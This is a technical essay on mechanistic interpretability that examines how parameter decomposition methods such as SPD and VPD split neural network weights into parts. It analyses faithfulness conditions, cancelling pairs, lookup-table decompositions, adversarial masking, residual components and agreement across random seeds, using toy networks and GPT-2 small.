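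SPD also found one subcomponent of $W_{\text{in}}$ for each function, with a closer match to the network and less shrinkage. Starting with exactly 100 subcomponents per matrix made the test somewhat easier for SPD. APD divided $W_{\text{out}}$ into about 100 parts, one per function, while SPD returned 50 subcomponents that were active together and made up the whole matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD's result was wrong because its number of components was badly chosen. The faithfulness loss cannot distinguish the two decompositions, because either set of parts can sum to $W_{\text{out}}$.

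SPD's decomposition also depends on how strongly it penalizes causal importance. When the penalty was too strong, SPD split $W_{\text{out}}$ into roughly one part per function too. But the output error was then high, and causal importances that should have been 1 were far lower, which is a reason to distrust that split.

Braun and colleagues also spread the 50 neurons over two layers. APD still found components that spanned both layers, but more of them combined two functions than in the single-layer network. SPD recovered the functions in this network and in the earlier three-layer network, but the results varied with the random seed. In the two-layer network, the subcomponents' contributions were systematically too large, and Bushnaq and colleagues do not know why. The faithfulness loss would show whether the sum was also too large or whether other subcomponents cancelled the excess.

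APD did worse on a network whose weights Braun and colleagues set by hand, so they knew what each weight was for. The network adds up whichever of four wave-shaped functions its inputs switch on, using separate neurons for each function. The best of many runs gave four mostly correct components, but some components had nonzero weights where the network's weights are zero, and some output weights that belonged in two of the components were in others instead. If the components summed to the network's weights, the spurious weights must have cancelled out.

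### Small transformers

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, from November 2025, does give a number for the sum. It applies SPD to a transformer with two layers, each with one attention head and no MLP. In every training sequence a special token appears twice, the second time at the end, and the network has to predict the token that followed its first appearance. The head in the first layer marks the token that comes right after the special token, and the head in the second layer then finds that token and copies it. Researchers call this arrangement an induction head.

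The decomposition covered the query, key and value matrices of both heads. Queries and keys determine which positions a head attends to, and values determine what it copies from them. Each matrix had 100 subcomponents available, but in five of the six matrices only one was ever active. In the second layer's value matrix 11 were active, probably because it has to carry the identity of one of 128 tokens. With a faithfulness coefficient of 1,000, the faithfulness loss was $3 \times 10^{-9}$, or a typical error of about 0.00005 per weight.

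Running only the causally important subcomponents changed the output very little, with a loss of about 0.0001. But the first head's attention pattern changed more, with a KL divergence of 0.385, compared with 0.002 for the second head. Much of this difference may lie at positions that have no effect, because only one position in the first layer matters for the answer. Still, the reduced network can give the same answer as the original while differing in some intermediate steps.

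The same paper decomposes GPT-2 small using just two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and the other about Tiger Woods playing golf. SPD found 96 active subcomponents. Three of them, in the first MLP, responded only to parts of the athletes' names. Suppressing the directions for one athlete's name in the original model made it much less likely to name that athlete's sport and had little effect on the other sentence.

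For this model the researchers raised the faithfulness coefficient to 1,000,000, but they do not report how closely the subcomponents summed to the weights. The editing result does not show this either. To suppress a subcomponent, they scaled its read and write vectors to length 1 and removed whatever the original matrix did along that pair of directions. The edit did not depend on the subcomponent's learned size, so it would have worked equally well if every subcomponent had been ten times too large.

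Two sentences also leave most of the model unused, and the researchers found that SPD could add a new mechanism there, such as one in the last layer that simply outputs the right sport. To discourage this, they added losses computed with only a random selection of matrices replaced at a time and the model's own weights kept in the rest, so that no invented mechanism could depend on the others being present.

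### Should the parts sum to the weights at all?

In an online discussion of SPD, a critic argued that the faithfulness loss leaves the method with almost nothing to discover. SPD works on one weight matrix at a time, and a matrix is a linear map. If a matrix handles more features than its dimensions can separate, the critic said, SPD returns the whole map, as it did with the identity. Otherwise it finds a basis, with one read vector per feature. The compressed-computation results seemed to fit, since SPD found 100 input directions in $W_{\text{in}}$ and returned $W_{\text{out}}$ whole. The critic considered $W_{\text{out}}$ the interesting matrix because it has to produce the results of 100 functions from 50 neurons.

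The critic also thought that the parts should sum to more than the weights. On this view, superposition means that a network uses the same weights for several computations at once, so adding up the computations counts those weights more than once. For example, the five full-strength parts of the identity matrix sum to 2.5 times the matrix, so requiring the parts to sum to the weights excludes them.

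A defender of SPD replied that networks are more than linear maps. A nonlinearity after a matrix can erase the small disturbances that inactive parts cause, and SPD can then split the matrix. This is why the expanding matrix in the toy model of superposition has five parts although it takes only two activations as input. The critic accepted that the objection might apply only to matrices with no nonlinearity after them. But these include the output matrix of every MLP in a transformer, whose results have a direct path to the model's output.

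The defender supported the sum requirement with existing theory, in which the weights of circuits in superposition add up to the network's weights. Although a network can represent more variables than it has activations, it cannot contain more circuits than it has weights. Circuits interfere because one circuit's weights respond to another's activations, but each circuit can still have its own vector in parameter space. Braun and colleagues call this additivity the assumption of parameter linearity. They say that it holds approximately in their toy networks, and that only experiments can show whether it holds in larger ones.

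The defender also thought SPD was right to leave $W_{\text{out}}$ whole. Building such a matrix from a separate readout for every function would add a lot of noise, so a network usually does better to use it as a single linear map. The defender admitted having mistakenly done the opposite in earlier theoretical work. The critic wanted evidence from real data, where interference between features might even be useful. The defender doubted this but did not pursue it. The two never agreed on whether a map that serves many features is one mechanism or many.

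The critic withdrew the word "superposition" in favour of "compressed computation", which only means computing more functions than there are neurons. The defender conceded that the compressed-computation network was a worse test than the SPD team had hoped. Bhagat, Molas Medina and colleagues (2025) had argued that *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*. In the critic's summary, the network does something odd with the noise from its random embedding. Braun and colleagues had chosen a separate name because they already suspected that the network's solution depends less on sparse inputs than superposition would require.

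The finding weakens the toy evidence that SPD can split a matrix into more subcomponents than the longer of its two sides. The defender was confident that it can, but conceded that no network in the SPD paper directly shows it. The 2 by 5 matrix, for example, splits into five parts, which only matches the length of its longer side. Recovering 100 read vectors from $W_{\text{in}}$ is also easier than it sounds, because 100 random vectors in 1,000 dimensions are almost certainly linearly independent, so a matrix could in principle read each one without interference. The language model decomposed with VPD does not clearly settle the matter either. It averages about 416 alive subcomponents per matrix, fewer than the shorter side's length of 768, although individual matrices may have many more.

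The critic's claim about the sum is weaker. It assumes that each feature passing through a linear map should have its own full-strength part. On that assumption, the faithfulness loss does give the wrong answer for the identity matrix. But those five parts would sum to a matrix that makes its input 2.5 times as large, and one would need to explain separately why the network does not do that.

### Dropping the sum

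Local loss landscape decomposition does not require its parts to sum to the weights, because its directions in parameter space reconstruct gradients instead. For each input, *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) measures the distance between the network's output and a reference, which is its output on another, randomly chosen input. The gradient $g$ of this distance describes how the distance would respond to a small change in each weight. If the input does not use some mechanism, small changes along that mechanism should not affect the output and should contribute nothing to $g$.

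Training then learns two linear maps. $V_{\text{in}}$ turns the gradient into one coefficient for each candidate direction. A selection step $\Lambda$ keeps only the largest coefficients, and $V_{\text{out}}$ turns these back into a gradient. The loss is the relative error

$$\frac{\lVert g - V_{\text{out}}\,\Lambda\,V_{\text{in}}\,g \rVert}{\lVert g \rVert}.$$

The columns of $V_{\text{out}}$ are the directions. Adding them up would be meaningless, because they all have length 1 and the method is as likely to find a direction as its opposite.

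On the toy model of superposition with five inputs, Chrisman and colleagues found five directions, nearly parallel to the network's encodings of the inputs. They attributed the 19% relative error to interference between features that are active together. Moving the weights along one direction mainly affected the output for the corresponding input, and moving them far enough switched that output off.

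The mechanisms of this network can therefore be located without any constraint on the sum, but their size is left undetermined. An SPD subcomponent can be subtracted directly, whereas someone using one of these directions has to decide how far to move along it. Gradients also describe only small changes. Bushnaq and colleagues stress that SPD instead removes parts, wholly or partly, and checks the effect on the output. The results can differ. For example, if an attention head attends almost entirely to one position, a small change to its weights barely changes where it attends, but removing them would spread its attention evenly.

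## Why a correct sum does not identify mechanisms

It is easy to produce parts that sum exactly to a network's weights without learning anything about the network. Choose every component but one at random, and let the last one be whatever is missing:

$$P_C = \theta^* - \sum_{c=1}^{C-1} P_c.$$

Each new random choice gives another parameter-faithful decomposition. Insisting on rank-one parts narrows the choice but still leaves infinitely many options. For example, the matrix $W$ from the earlier sections equals

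$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 6 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3(1-t) & 6 \\ 1-t & 2 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 3t & 0 \\ 1+t & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

for every number $t$, and both matrices on the right always have rank one. Setting $t$ to 0 gives the subcomponents $A$ and $B$, and setting it to 1 gives the two columns of $W$.

The best value of $t$ depends on the inputs. On $(2, -1)$, the left-hand part outputs $-2t \cdot (3, 1)$, so dropping it leaves the result unchanged only if $t = 0$. If the network received only $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, $t = 1$ would be better, because each input would need just one of the two parts.

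### The whole network as one part

Treating the whole network as one component gives a correct sum, and only the simplicity requirement rules it out. VPD's rank-one subcomponents partly meet that requirement, but Bushnaq and colleagues do not consider the limit on rank sufficient.

Even a rank-one subcomponent can contain more than one mechanism, because two rank-one matrices with the same read vector or the same write vector have a rank-one sum. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a theoretical network that runs 64 rank-one circuits, one at a time, in layers 21 neurons wide. The circuits form groups of eight that share their source or target neurons, so one subcomponent could combine a whole group. The penalty on causal importance would not discourage this merging, because an input needs one subcomponent either way. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of the same problem in some VPD decompositions,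 where a subcomponent seemed to do one job when its dot product with the activations was strongly positive and an unrelated job when it was strongly negative.

VPD therefore adds a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of positions at which a part is important. If a part has causal importance 1 at $n$ of the $N$ positions in a batch and 0 elsewhere, it costs

$$\frac{n}{N}\log_2(1+n).$$

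A part that is important at 500 of 1,000 positions incurs a penalty of 4.48. Two parts that are important at 250 positions each incur a combined penalty of 3.99, so separating them lowers the penalty during training. Bushnaq and colleagues are not confident that this is the best penalty, and they say the field has no principled general measure of how simple a part's computation is.

### Two parts that cancel

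One can also add parts to a good decomposition without disturbing its sum. Take any vector $D$ in parameter space and add both $D$ and $-D$ to the list of components. On some input they may form the cancelling pair described earlier, with $D$ adding 5 to an output and $-D$ subtracting 5. With masks $m_1$ and $m_2$, the pair changes the output by

$$5(m_1 - m_2).$$

This is zero if both parts run or neither does, so someone who compared only those two cases would conclude that the pair is unimportant, whatever $D$ contains.

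VPD deals with this through mechanistic faithfulness. Let $I(x)$ be the set of components that are causally important on input $x$. A decomposition is mechanistically faithful if

$$f\Big(x; \sum_{c \in S} P_c\Big) \approx f(x; \theta^*) \quad \text{for every } S \text{ that includes } I(x).$$

In training, VPD extends this condition to partial ablation. When $S$ contains all the components, the condition only restates that they sum to the original network. When $S$ is $I(x)$, it is the familiar test of running the important components alone. The sets in between add new requirements. At an average position in VPD's language model, there are about $10^{2940}$ ways to delete some of the alive subcomponents that are not used at that position.

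The condition applies to the cancelling pair as follows:

1. Suppose that both parts have causal importance 0. Then $S$ may contain $D$ without $-D$, which changes the output by 5 and violates the condition.
2. Raising the importance of $D$ alone to 1 does not help, because $S$ may still leave out $-D$.
3. Both parts must therefore have importance 1.

If the network really contains two mechanisms that oppose each other on this input, Bushnaq and colleagues want both to count as important. If $D$ does not correspond to a mechanism in the network, the importance penalty now applies to two extra parts wherever they affect the output, and training can avoid this by shrinking $D$ to zero. So the condition prevents the pair from passing as unimportant, but removing the pair requires the penalty. A decomposition with the whole network as its only part satisfies mechanistic faithfulness trivially,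 because $S$ then has to be the whole network.

Whether a cancelling pair meets the condition also depends on how one groups the parts. If the two parts belong to a single mechanism and share one mask, they can only be removed together, and the group is unimportant on inputs where they cancel. VPD applies the condition to rank-one subcomponents and groups them only afterwards. Bushnaq and colleagues note that this makes the condition stricter than necessary, but they do not know whether it causes substantial problems in practice.

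### A lookup table with a correct sum

The most instructive bad decomposition in Bushnaq and colleagues' discussion has one made-up part for every training example. For each example $x$, they imagine a low-rank component $\theta_x$ that gives the network's exact output on $x$ when it runs alone. It has causal importance 1 on $x$ and 0 on every other input. The made-up parts will not normally sum to the weights, so one more part makes up the difference:

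$$\theta_{\text{left}} = \theta^* - \sum_x \theta_x.$$

This leftover part has causal importance 0 on every input. The decomposition now has a correct sum, reproduces every training output, and uses one simple part per input. But it is only a table of memorised answers and does not describe what the network would do with a new input.

Such a table is easy to build for the matrix $W$. Let the training examples be $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, for which $W$ outputs $(3, 2)$ and $(9, 4)$. For any example $x$, the rank-one matrix with write vector $Wx$ and read vector $x / \lVert x \rVert^2$ gives the right output. This produces

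$$\theta_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \theta_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 4.5 & 4.5 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \theta_{\text{left}} = \begin{pmatrix} -4.5 & 1.5 \\ -2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Building $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ required only the outputs of $W$, not its entries. The table below gives the output for each set of parts that includes the part made for the input.

| Input | Its own part alone | With the other example's part | With the leftover part | All three |
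|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$ | $(3, 2)$ | $(7.5, 4)$ | $(-1.5, 0)$ | $(3, 2)$ |
| $(1, 1)$ | $(9, 4)$ | $(12, 6)$ | $(6, 2)$ | $(9, 4)$ |

Running an input's own part alone gives the correct output, and so does running all the parts. The two sets in between give wrong outputs, so the decomposition is not mechanistically faithful. Changing the causal importances can't make it faithful. If $\theta_2$ also counted as important on $(1, 0)$, the set $\{\theta_1, \theta_2\}$ would still be permitted and would still output $(7.5, 4)$. Only the leftover part can correct this output, and its importance is always 0.

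The lookup table fails for the same reason as the cancelling pair. On each input, the part made for that input already gives the right answer, so the outputs of the other parts must sum to zero. On $(1, 0)$, $\theta_2$ outputs $(4.5, 2)$ and the leftover part outputs $(-4.5, -2)$.

Lookup tables are an extreme case, but training does produce similar shortcuts. Bushnaq and colleagues report that when they train on the error from running the important parts alone, they can easily make that error almost zero. They leave it out of the training loss because, if it were included, a low error would be weak evidence that the decomposition had captured the network's computation.

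A milder shortcut is feature splitting, in which many narrow parts replace a more general mechanism. VPD should gain nothing from splitting, because masks that switch on the supposedly unimportant parts would then spoil the output. A test on the language model supports this. Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD with half, one, two and four times the usual number of subcomponents. Each run ended with 6,500 to 7,000 subcomponents that were active at least once per million tokens, with about the same sparsity and output error. In transcoders, by contrast, the number of live units grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size.

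### Combining explanations of single inputs

Bushnaq and colleagues want mechanistic faithfulness mainly because it should allow researchers to build up an account of a whole network from explanations of single inputs. Suppose the parts in $S_1$ explain the output on $x_1$ and those in $S_2$ explain the output on $x_2$. The union $S_1 \cup S_2$ includes everything important on $x_1$, so it must reproduce the output on $x_1$. It also includes everything important on $x_2$, so

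$$f\Big(x_i; \sum_{c \in S_1 \cup S_2} P_c\Big) \approx f(x_i; \theta^*) \quad \text{for } i = 1, 2.$$

One could extend this from single inputs to a narrow behaviour, such as closing brackets, and then to more of what the model does. The lookup table shows what happens without the condition. Each of its explanations works alone, but the union of $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ outputs $(7.5, 4)$ instead of $(3, 2)$ and $(12, 6)$ instead of $(9, 4)$.

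The argument is valid, but it shows only that the combined parts are enough to produce the right outputs. They may not produce them in the same way as before. A part from $S_2$ may change the activations inside the network on $x_1$, as long as later steps undo the change. An explanation of how the parts in $S_1$ interact could then be wrong for the union. Bushnaq and colleagues' explanations are graphs that trace how strongly parts influence one another, and they acknowledge that nobody could compute the model's output from such a graph alone.

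Redundancy causes a different problem. In the earlier example, a network runs two identical circuits and answers correctly if either one works. Giving both circuits importance 0 violates the condition, because one could then remove both. Giving one importance 1 and the other 0 satisfies it, because every permitted set then includes a working circuit. This also has a lower importance penalty than giving both importance 1. A mechanistically faithful decomposition can therefore omit a circuit that the network runs on every input, and which of the two it omits is arbitrary. Unions of such explanations would still give the right outputs but would not reveal that the network has a backup.

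The union of two explanations is one of the permitted sets, so its error can't exceed the worst error over all of them, but in a real network that worst error may be large. Bushnaq and colleagues say it is unclear whether their decomposition is robust enough for explanations to be combined. A direct test would be to run the important parts for many related inputs together and measure the error on each input. Random masks are a poor substitute because the parts that matter for related inputs are not a random selection.

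### Random masks and worst-case masks

Nobody can check every permitted set of masks, so training has to sample them. As before, each mask is $m = g + (1-g)r$, with $r$ free between 0 and 1. Let $W'(r)$ stand for the network's matrices with these masks applied, and let $D$ measure the difference between two outputs, which for language models is the KL divergence. Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the stochastic reconstruction loss with SPD. For $B$ inputs and $K$ random draws of all the $r$ values, it is

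$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{stochastic}} = \frac{1}{KB}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{b=1}^{B} D\Big(f(x_b; W),\, f\big(x_b; W'(r^{(k)})\big)\Big), \qquad r \sim \text{Uniform}(0,1).$$

One draw per training step was enough in both SPD and VPD, but the permitted range of the masks matters. SPD's implementation let causal importances, and so masks, fall slightly below 0. Bushnaq and colleagues later found that this made training unstable and accounted for most of the spurious splitting that SPD had shown when its importance penalty was too strong.

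Random masks easily expose a single cancelling pair. If both parts wrongly have importance 0, the squared change in the output averages about 4.2, compared with 25 in the worst case. Random masks are much less likely to expose a fault that involves many parts. If an output breaks only when 20 particular masks each fall in a particular tenth of their range, the chance of this in one draw is 1 in $10^{20}$. VPD trained for 400,000 steps on batches of 64 texts with 512 positions each, or about 13 billion positions, so random sampling would almost certainly miss the fault. Even when sampling finds a rare fault, it has little effect on the average loss. For example, an error of 40 that occurs once in a million draws adds only 0.00004.

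In theory, an average error of exactly zero would still rule out such faults. In practice the error is never zero, so the worst case can be far worse than the average suggests. Bushnaq and colleagues found random masks sufficient for many toy networks, but they ran into several problems with language models that they attribute to neglecting the worst case. VPD therefore adds the adversarial reconstruction loss,

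$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial}} = \max_{r}\, \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} D\Big(f(x_b; W),\, f\big(x_b; W'(r)\big)\Big).$$

To approximate the maximum, an optimiser calculates how the error would respond to a small change in each $r$, moves each $r$ in the direction that increases the error, and moves any that leave the range from 0 to 1 back into it. It does the same for the mask of the residual component. The search can miss the true maximum, so the result is only a lower bound on the worst error.

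A thorough search at every training step would take too much compute, so during training the optimiser makes three updates per batch, starting from the values of $r$ it reached on the previous batch. However, the decomposition might learn to hold the optimiser at values from which it can't find larger errors. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore start from new values and take more steps during evaluation. They also keep the stochastic loss in training, with the same weight as the adversarial loss. This prevents training from stalling early on and from worsening results on typical masks to improve them on the worst ones.

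A control decomposition of the language model, trained without the adversarial loss but with otherwise identical settings, had higher cross-entropy loss than the one trained with it, especially when $r$ was small. When $r$ is small, the unimportant parts are almost entirely removed, which is close to explaining an output by its important parts alone. The result makes sense because random sampling hardly ever produces this case, since thousands of independent masks would all have to be low at once, while the adversary can set them all low if that increases the loss.

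However, the comparison uses only one control run with one model, and Bushnaq and colleagues plot the results without giving the values. It also shows only that the outputs hold up better. The control may have found mostly the same parts but assigned them less accurate causal importances.

### Can a decomposition be too robust?

A perfect adversary might also reject decompositions that most researchers would accept. Bushnaq and colleagues raise this objection themselves, using theoretical networks that pack more circuits into a layer than it has neurons. Only a few circuits run on a given input, but the inactive ones still add a little interference. The interference is harmless as long as the circuits' contributions to it are unrelated, because most of it cancels.

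Suppose that 100 inactive circuits each add either 0.1 or $-0.1$ to an output. With random signs, the total typically has a magnitude of about 1, and random masks on the circuits change it by about 0.6. But an adversary that removes every circuit with a negative contribution and keeps the roughly 50 positive ones gets a total of about 5. The typical total and the change from random masks grow with the square root of the number of circuits, while the adversary's total grows in proportion to it. With 10,000 circuits, the total would be about 10 without masks and about 500 with the adversary's.

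Under a strict reading of mechanistic faithfulness, many of the inactive circuits would count as important. The explanation of each input would then include many circuits that have almost nothing to do with that input.

Bushnaq and colleagues reply that the adversary should look for systematic faults, not tailor its masks to the noise on a single input. They therefore make it use the same values of $r$ for every text in a batch. If the signs of the interference vary independently from text to text, a circuit that adds 0.1 on some texts will subtract 0.1 on others. With 128 texts, the best shared choice of circuits would shift the average output by only about 0.35. A fault that affects all the texts in the same way would still shift the average by its full amount.

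They defend this restriction by considering how people would use a decomposition. For example, someone might erase a model's knowledge of biology by removing the parts that matter only for biology. Those masks would be very unlikely to match the noise on an unrelated text, and if they did, the edited model would go wrong only on that text, whereas a systematic fault could damage it on many texts.

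Sharing masks across texts is a sensible way to separate noise from faults, because the adversary must then do damage on average. But the same averaging can hide a real fault that affects only a rare kind of text. If one text in 128 is affected, its error gets less than 1% of the weight in the average, so the adversary may do more damage by attacking something else.

VPD also applies the restriction only in evaluation. In training, each position of each text in the batch has its own values of $r$. These values carry over to the next batch, where the same slot holds a different text, so they can't specialise fully to one text. But the optimiser still updates them three times on each new text, so it can exploit some of the noise. The training loss may therefore penalise harmless interference that the evaluation is designed to ignore.

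Sharing masks also doesn't settle how long the adversary should search, which matters because a longer search can find larger errors. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying answer, but suggest requiring enough robustness for the ablations that people will realistically perform on the inputs they care about. They also concede that inactive circuits take some part in the computation, so a description that omits them is only mostly faithful. Mechanistic faithfulness is therefore a matter of degree, and the acceptable degree depends on what the decomposition is for.

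### The steps inside the network

Mechanistic faithfulness is stricter than the usual output test because it covers many combinations of masks, but each combination still only has to produce the right final output. A masked network could do this through different intermediate steps, as happened with one of the attention patterns in the induction-head network.

Bushnaq and colleagues compared the activations inside the masked language model with those of the original. With random masks, the mean squared error was 0.41. They also trained a version of VPD with an extra loss on these activations, which reduced the error only to 0.33. They take the small improvement as a sign that the usual losses already preserve most of what direct training would. They don't normally train on hidden activations, because a perfect copy would also reproduce interference that has no effect on the output.

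The comparison is only partly reassuring. One can't tell whether an error of 0.41 is small without knowing how much the activations vary. The modest improvement could mean that most of the remaining error is harmless interference, or that the extra loss was too weak relative to the others. The error between the masked model's intermediate steps and the original's was also about twice as high, at 0.85, when the masks were equal to the causal importances. This setting removes the unimportant parts completely and is the closest to an explanation in terms of important parts.

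### Agreement between random seeds

If the training losses picked out a single correct set of mechanisms, repeated runs should find it. Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD on the language model with five random seeds. They matched each part from one run to the part from another run that was closest in direction, then averaged the cosine similarities of the matched pairs. An average of 1 would mean every part had a counterpart with exactly the same direction. They made the same comparison for transcoders and for VPD before training.

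| Parts compared | Average best match | Before training |
|---|---|---|
| VPD, rank-one subcomponents | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| VPD, write vectors only | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| VPD, read vectors only | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| VPD, subcomponents grouped into components | 0.32 | – |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on the final output | 0.44 | – |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained on the final output | 0.35 | – |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on activations | 0.81 | – |
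| Cross-layer transcoders, trained on activations | 0.61 | – |

VPD's subcomponents agree far more than chance would produce, so training finds some common structure. But a cosine of 0.28 is far from 1 and corresponds to an angle of about 74 degrees. It is not directly comparable with the transcoder figures, because the cosine between two rank-one matrices is the product of the cosines of their write vectors and their read vectors. Two subcomponents whose vectors match at 0.48 and 0.52 would score only 0.25 as matrices. Comparing single vectors is fairer, and on that basis VPD is slightly more consistent than transcoders trained on the final output and clearly less consistent than those trained on activations.

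This low agreement weakens one of the arguments that VPD avoids feature splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues checked how many live parts had more than one close match in a larger decomposition, counting a cosine above 0.5 between write vectors as a match. The figure was 2.7% for VPD, comparing the smallest run with the largest, and 57% for per-layer transcoders. But even between VPD runs of the same size, the average best match is only 0.48. Many subcomponents probably have no match at all, so a low rate of multiple matches doesn't show that the larger run avoided splitting them.

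Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much the disagreement between seeds matters. They suspect that a network may have many equally good decompositions, all mechanistically faithful, and they consider faithfulness more important than agreement. It is possible that there are many such decompositions, and this would fit the many valid explanations that Méloux and colleagues found for tiny networks. If so, the parts from any single run couldn't be called *the* mechanisms of the network.

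Runs with different seeds could also differ for less fundamental reasons. Training may stop at different imperfect solutions, or the runs may divide the same mechanisms differently, as with the identity matrix in the toy networks, where the individual subcomponents were arbitrary and only their sum was meaningful. If the runs only divided the same mechanisms differently, grouping the subcomponents should make them agree much more, but it raised the agreement only from 0.28 to 0.32. Better grouping might still reveal more agreement, because Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune their method carefully and it ignores parts that work together at different positions in a text.

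## How a residual component can hold unexplained structure

In VPD, the parts always sum exactly to the network's weights, because Bushnaq and colleagues give every weight matrix one extra part that contains whatever the subcomponents miss. For a matrix $W$ with subcomponents $U_cV_c^\top$, this residual component is

$$\Delta = W - \sum_c U_c V_c^\top.$$

Adding the residual $\Delta$ to the subcomponents gives $W$, whatever the subcomponents are. In the running example, the subcomponents $0.9A$ and $B$ leave a residual of $0.1A$. Parameter faithfulness is now true by definition, so it is no longer evidence that a decomposition is good. If the network behaves the same without the residual, the subcomponents can account for the behaviour. If not, part of the mechanism is in the residual, which has not been decomposed.

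### How the residual differs from other parts

| | Subcomponent | Residual component |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | One | Up to the full rank of the matrix |
| Causal importance | Predicted for each input | Zero by definition |
| Cost in the importance penalties | Grows with its importance | None |
| Masks at each text position | One for each subcomponent | One for the whole residual |
| Interpretation | Labels based on example texts | None |

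The residual can be much more complicated than a subcomponent. In one of the language model's 768 by 3,072 matrices, two vectors with 3,840 numbers in total determine a rank-one subcomponent. The residual has a separate entry for each of the 2.4 million weights and can have a rank as high as 768. Bushnaq and colleagues say this is why they particularly want to keep computations that affect the output out of the residual.

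Bushnaq and colleagues set the causal importance of every residual to zero because they reason that a residual should never be necessary. The auxiliary network that predicts causal importance has 38,912 outputs, one for each subcomponent, and none for the 24 residuals. Weights in a residual therefore don't add to the number of active parts, even if they would in a subcomponent.

The residual's causal importance of zero also keeps it out of the later analysis. Bushnaq and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, write short labels for the 10,000 most frequently active subcomponents. For each one, they gave it up to 30 passages in which the subcomponent's causal importance exceeded 0.1. The residual has no such passages. They also group subcomponents into larger components by which ones are important at the same time, and this method can't include the residual.

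The single mask is easy to overlook. With a mask $m_\Delta$ for the residual, the network runs on

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\,U_cV_c^\top + m_\Delta\,\Delta.$$

Suppose that one direction in $\Delta$ adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. The same mask value $m_\Delta$ scales both, so if their effects simply add up, they contribute $5m_\Delta - 5m_\Delta = 0$ for every mask. If the two directions were separate subcomponents, a mask that removed only one of them would change the output and reveal the cancellation. Masking therefore tests the residual less strictly than it would test its pieces separately.

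### If the residual were always on

To see why the residual needs a mask at all, suppose that training always left it on, with $m_\Delta = 1$. Substituting the definition of $\Delta$ gives

$$W' = W - \sum_c (1 - m_c)\,U_cV_c^\top.$$

If the residual were never masked, the network would run on its original weights minus whatever the masks removed from the subcomponents. The simplest way to make masking harmless is to set every $U_c$ to zero, so that $\Delta = W$, and $W' = W$ for every choice of masks. The outputs then match the original network's under random and adversarial masks, no subcomponent is active on any input, and both importance penalties are zero. This decomposition even counts as mechanistically faithful, as long as every permitted set of parts includes the residual, but it explains nothing. Only the Delta-L2 penalty, which grows with the size of the residual, would discourage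 this solution.

The training objective would also favor moving gradually towards this solution, because the smaller a subcomponent gets, the safer it is to ablate and the lower its causal importance can be. On the input $(2, 1)$, $W$ outputs $(12, 6)$, and removing $A$ changes this to $(0, 2)$. If $A$ shrinks to a tenth of its size and the residual takes over the rest, removing what remains of $A$ changes the output only to $(10.8, 5.6)$.

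VPD blocks this by masking the residual, both at random and adversarially, like any other part with causal importance zero. With $\Delta = W$, a mask of 0.5 would halve the matrix's output, and a mask of 0 would remove it. Bushnaq and colleagues report that setting all 24 matrices to zero in the language model gives a KL divergence of about 67 from the original. To avoid such errors, training has to put the weights the network needs into subcomponents, where a high causal importance can keep them unmasked.

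SPD would also rule out the degenerate case, because it leaves the residual out of every masked run, as if $m_\Delta$ were always 0. But it never tests the model with the residual present and some subcomponents missing. VPD also tests this case, so a residual that works correctly only alongside certain supposedly unimportant subcomponents can raise the error.

### What masking can miss

Masking tests whether the network's output stays about the same, on average over many texts, when the residual is partly or wholly removed. The residual can pass this test and still contain some kinds of structure.

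One is a large number of weak effects. Capturing an effect in a subcomponent has a cost, because the subcomponent must then count as important wherever the effect matters. With the coefficients that Bushnaq and colleagues used, a part with causal importance 1 at a single position in a batch costs

$$0.0002 + 0.0001 \cdot \log_2 2 = 0.0003$$

at that position. The random and adversarial output errors each have a coefficient of 0.5. Even if leaving the part out raised both errors by the full amount, it would be cheaper to leave it out whenever the KL divergence at that position rose by less than 0.0003. One such effect hardly matters, but a residual with hundreds of independent directions can hold many of them, with no single direction standing out.

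The single mask makes these weak effects harder to detect. In the earlier example, an adversary with a separate mask for each of 100 inactive circuits could raise their total effect from about 1 to about 5. If all 100 circuits were in the residual, the adversary could only scale their total effect down from about 1 towards zero. Moving the circuits into the residual would therefore make the decomposition look more robust without changing the network.

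Rare behaviours can also escape the test. The penalties just compared do not favour leaving them out, because a subcomponent for a rare behaviour is penalised only at the few positions where it is important. But a behaviour has to appear in the data before it can be captured or tested. Bushnaq and colleagues measured robustness to adversarial masks on 65,536 positions (128 texts of 512 positions each). A behaviour that occurs once in ten million positions would have less than a 1% chance of appearing there. It would occur about 1,300 times during VPD's training, but usually at only one of the 32,768 positions in its batch. Even if a subcomponent did capture it, the subcomponent's mean causal importance would be about one in ten million, too low for it to count as alive.

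The residual can also hold backup mechanisms undetected, because the permitted masks never remove parts with causal importance 1. Suppose again that a network runs two identical circuits and needs only one. If the subcomponents contain one circuit, with importance 1, the other can be in the residual, and switching the residual off doesn't change the output. The backup affects the output only when the first circuit is removed, and no permitted mask removes it.

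Unexplained structure in a residual would be a serious problem for editing. If the residual contained a backup like the one Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, someone could delete every part associated with a behaviour and find that the behaviour was still there, with nothing in the list of parts to explain why.

### Leftover weights in ordinary subcomponents

A small residual does not necessarily mean that the decomposition explains more, because weights can move out of the residual without being explained. In the lookup table described earlier, the formal residual is zero because the leftover part makes the sum exact, even though that part never counts as important. This construction suggests that an actual VPD decomposition could do something similar, but Bushnaq and colleagues do not report observing it.

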